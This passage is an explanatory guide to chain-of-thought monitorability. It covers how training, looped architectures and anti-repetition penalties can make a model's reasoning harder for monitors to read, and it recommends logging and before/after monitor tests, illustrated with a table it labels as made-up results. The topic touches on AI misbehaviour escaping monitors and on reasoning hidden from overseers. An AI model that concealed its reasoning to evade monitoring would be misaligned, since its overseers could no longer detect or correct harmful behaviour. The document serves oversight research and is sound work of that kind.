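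OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examines how training affects monitorability. Models that learned to predict text more accurately in their initial training could solve more problems without a chain of thought, as could models with some newer architectures. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers call their measures of these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

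Some of those architectures are called "looped" language models because they pass their internal state through the same layers several times before writing a token, which is unrelated to repeated text. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) is about these models. Davies and Bearman note media reports that GPT-6 Astra uses this design, which OpenAI has not clearly confirmed.

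A model that writes less of its reasoning has fewer chances to repeat itself, so its loop rate can fall while it becomes harder to monitor. The loop rate is more informative when reported with the average length of the reasoning and a measure of what the model can do without written reasoning.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. Long reasoning also gives the most opportunity for loops, so preventing and recording them matters most on tasks where monitors are most likely to detect misbehaviour.

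### Records and tests to keep

When a program cuts repeated text, it should save the original in a place that the agent can't change. The agent can continue from the shortened version, and the monitor can read it with exact copies collapsed, but an investigator may later need every token. Each loop should also leave a record that includes:

- The model version, decoding settings and detector.
- Where the loop began and ended, the length of the repeated passage and the number of copies.
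- What the system did in response, and where the removed text is stored.
- The first new action after the loop, and whether the agent gave a reason for it.
- Whether a monitor reviewed the whole text, part of it or none, and whether the monitor itself finished.

Developers can use these records to report a loop rate for monitored work, along with their definition of a loop. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish an indicator for each of their five conditions: outside access to the reasoning and details of the architecture, legibility, faithfulness, the share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor, and the advantage over monitoring actions alone. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each left out at least one indicator, although every indicator had appeared in some developer's disclosures. A loop rate is not on the list, but it would help readers interpret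 a legibility score that covers only finished answers.

The developer should run the same monitor before and after anti-loop training, on examples where the correct verdict is known. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released test data and code for this in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Their main metric, g-mean², in its simplest form multiplies the share of bad runs the monitor flags by the share of good runs it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores 0. The table uses made-up results.

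| Model | Bad runs flagged | Good runs cleared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 95% | 0.76 |
| Trained without the repetition penalty | 78% | 95% | 0.74 |
| Trained with the penalty | 60% | 95% | 0.57 |

Here the penalty accounts for nearly all of the loss. Without the middle row, the developer couldn't tell whether the penalty or the rest of the training was responsible.

An overall monitoring score can rise while results get worse on runs that never looped, so the developer should report the results for those runs separately. The developer should also repeat the test with a monitor that sees only the actions.

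If the reasoning has become less informative, the first remedy to try is a weaker or more local penalty. Bakker and Anwar propose another remedy, an extra training stage that rewards chains of thought for carrying information about the model's output. It uses no monitor and no labelled examples of bad behaviour, and it improved monitorability in all three kinds of degraded model they tested. A developer who adds this stage should measure the loop rate again, because the stage changes the same text that the anti-loop training was meant to fix.
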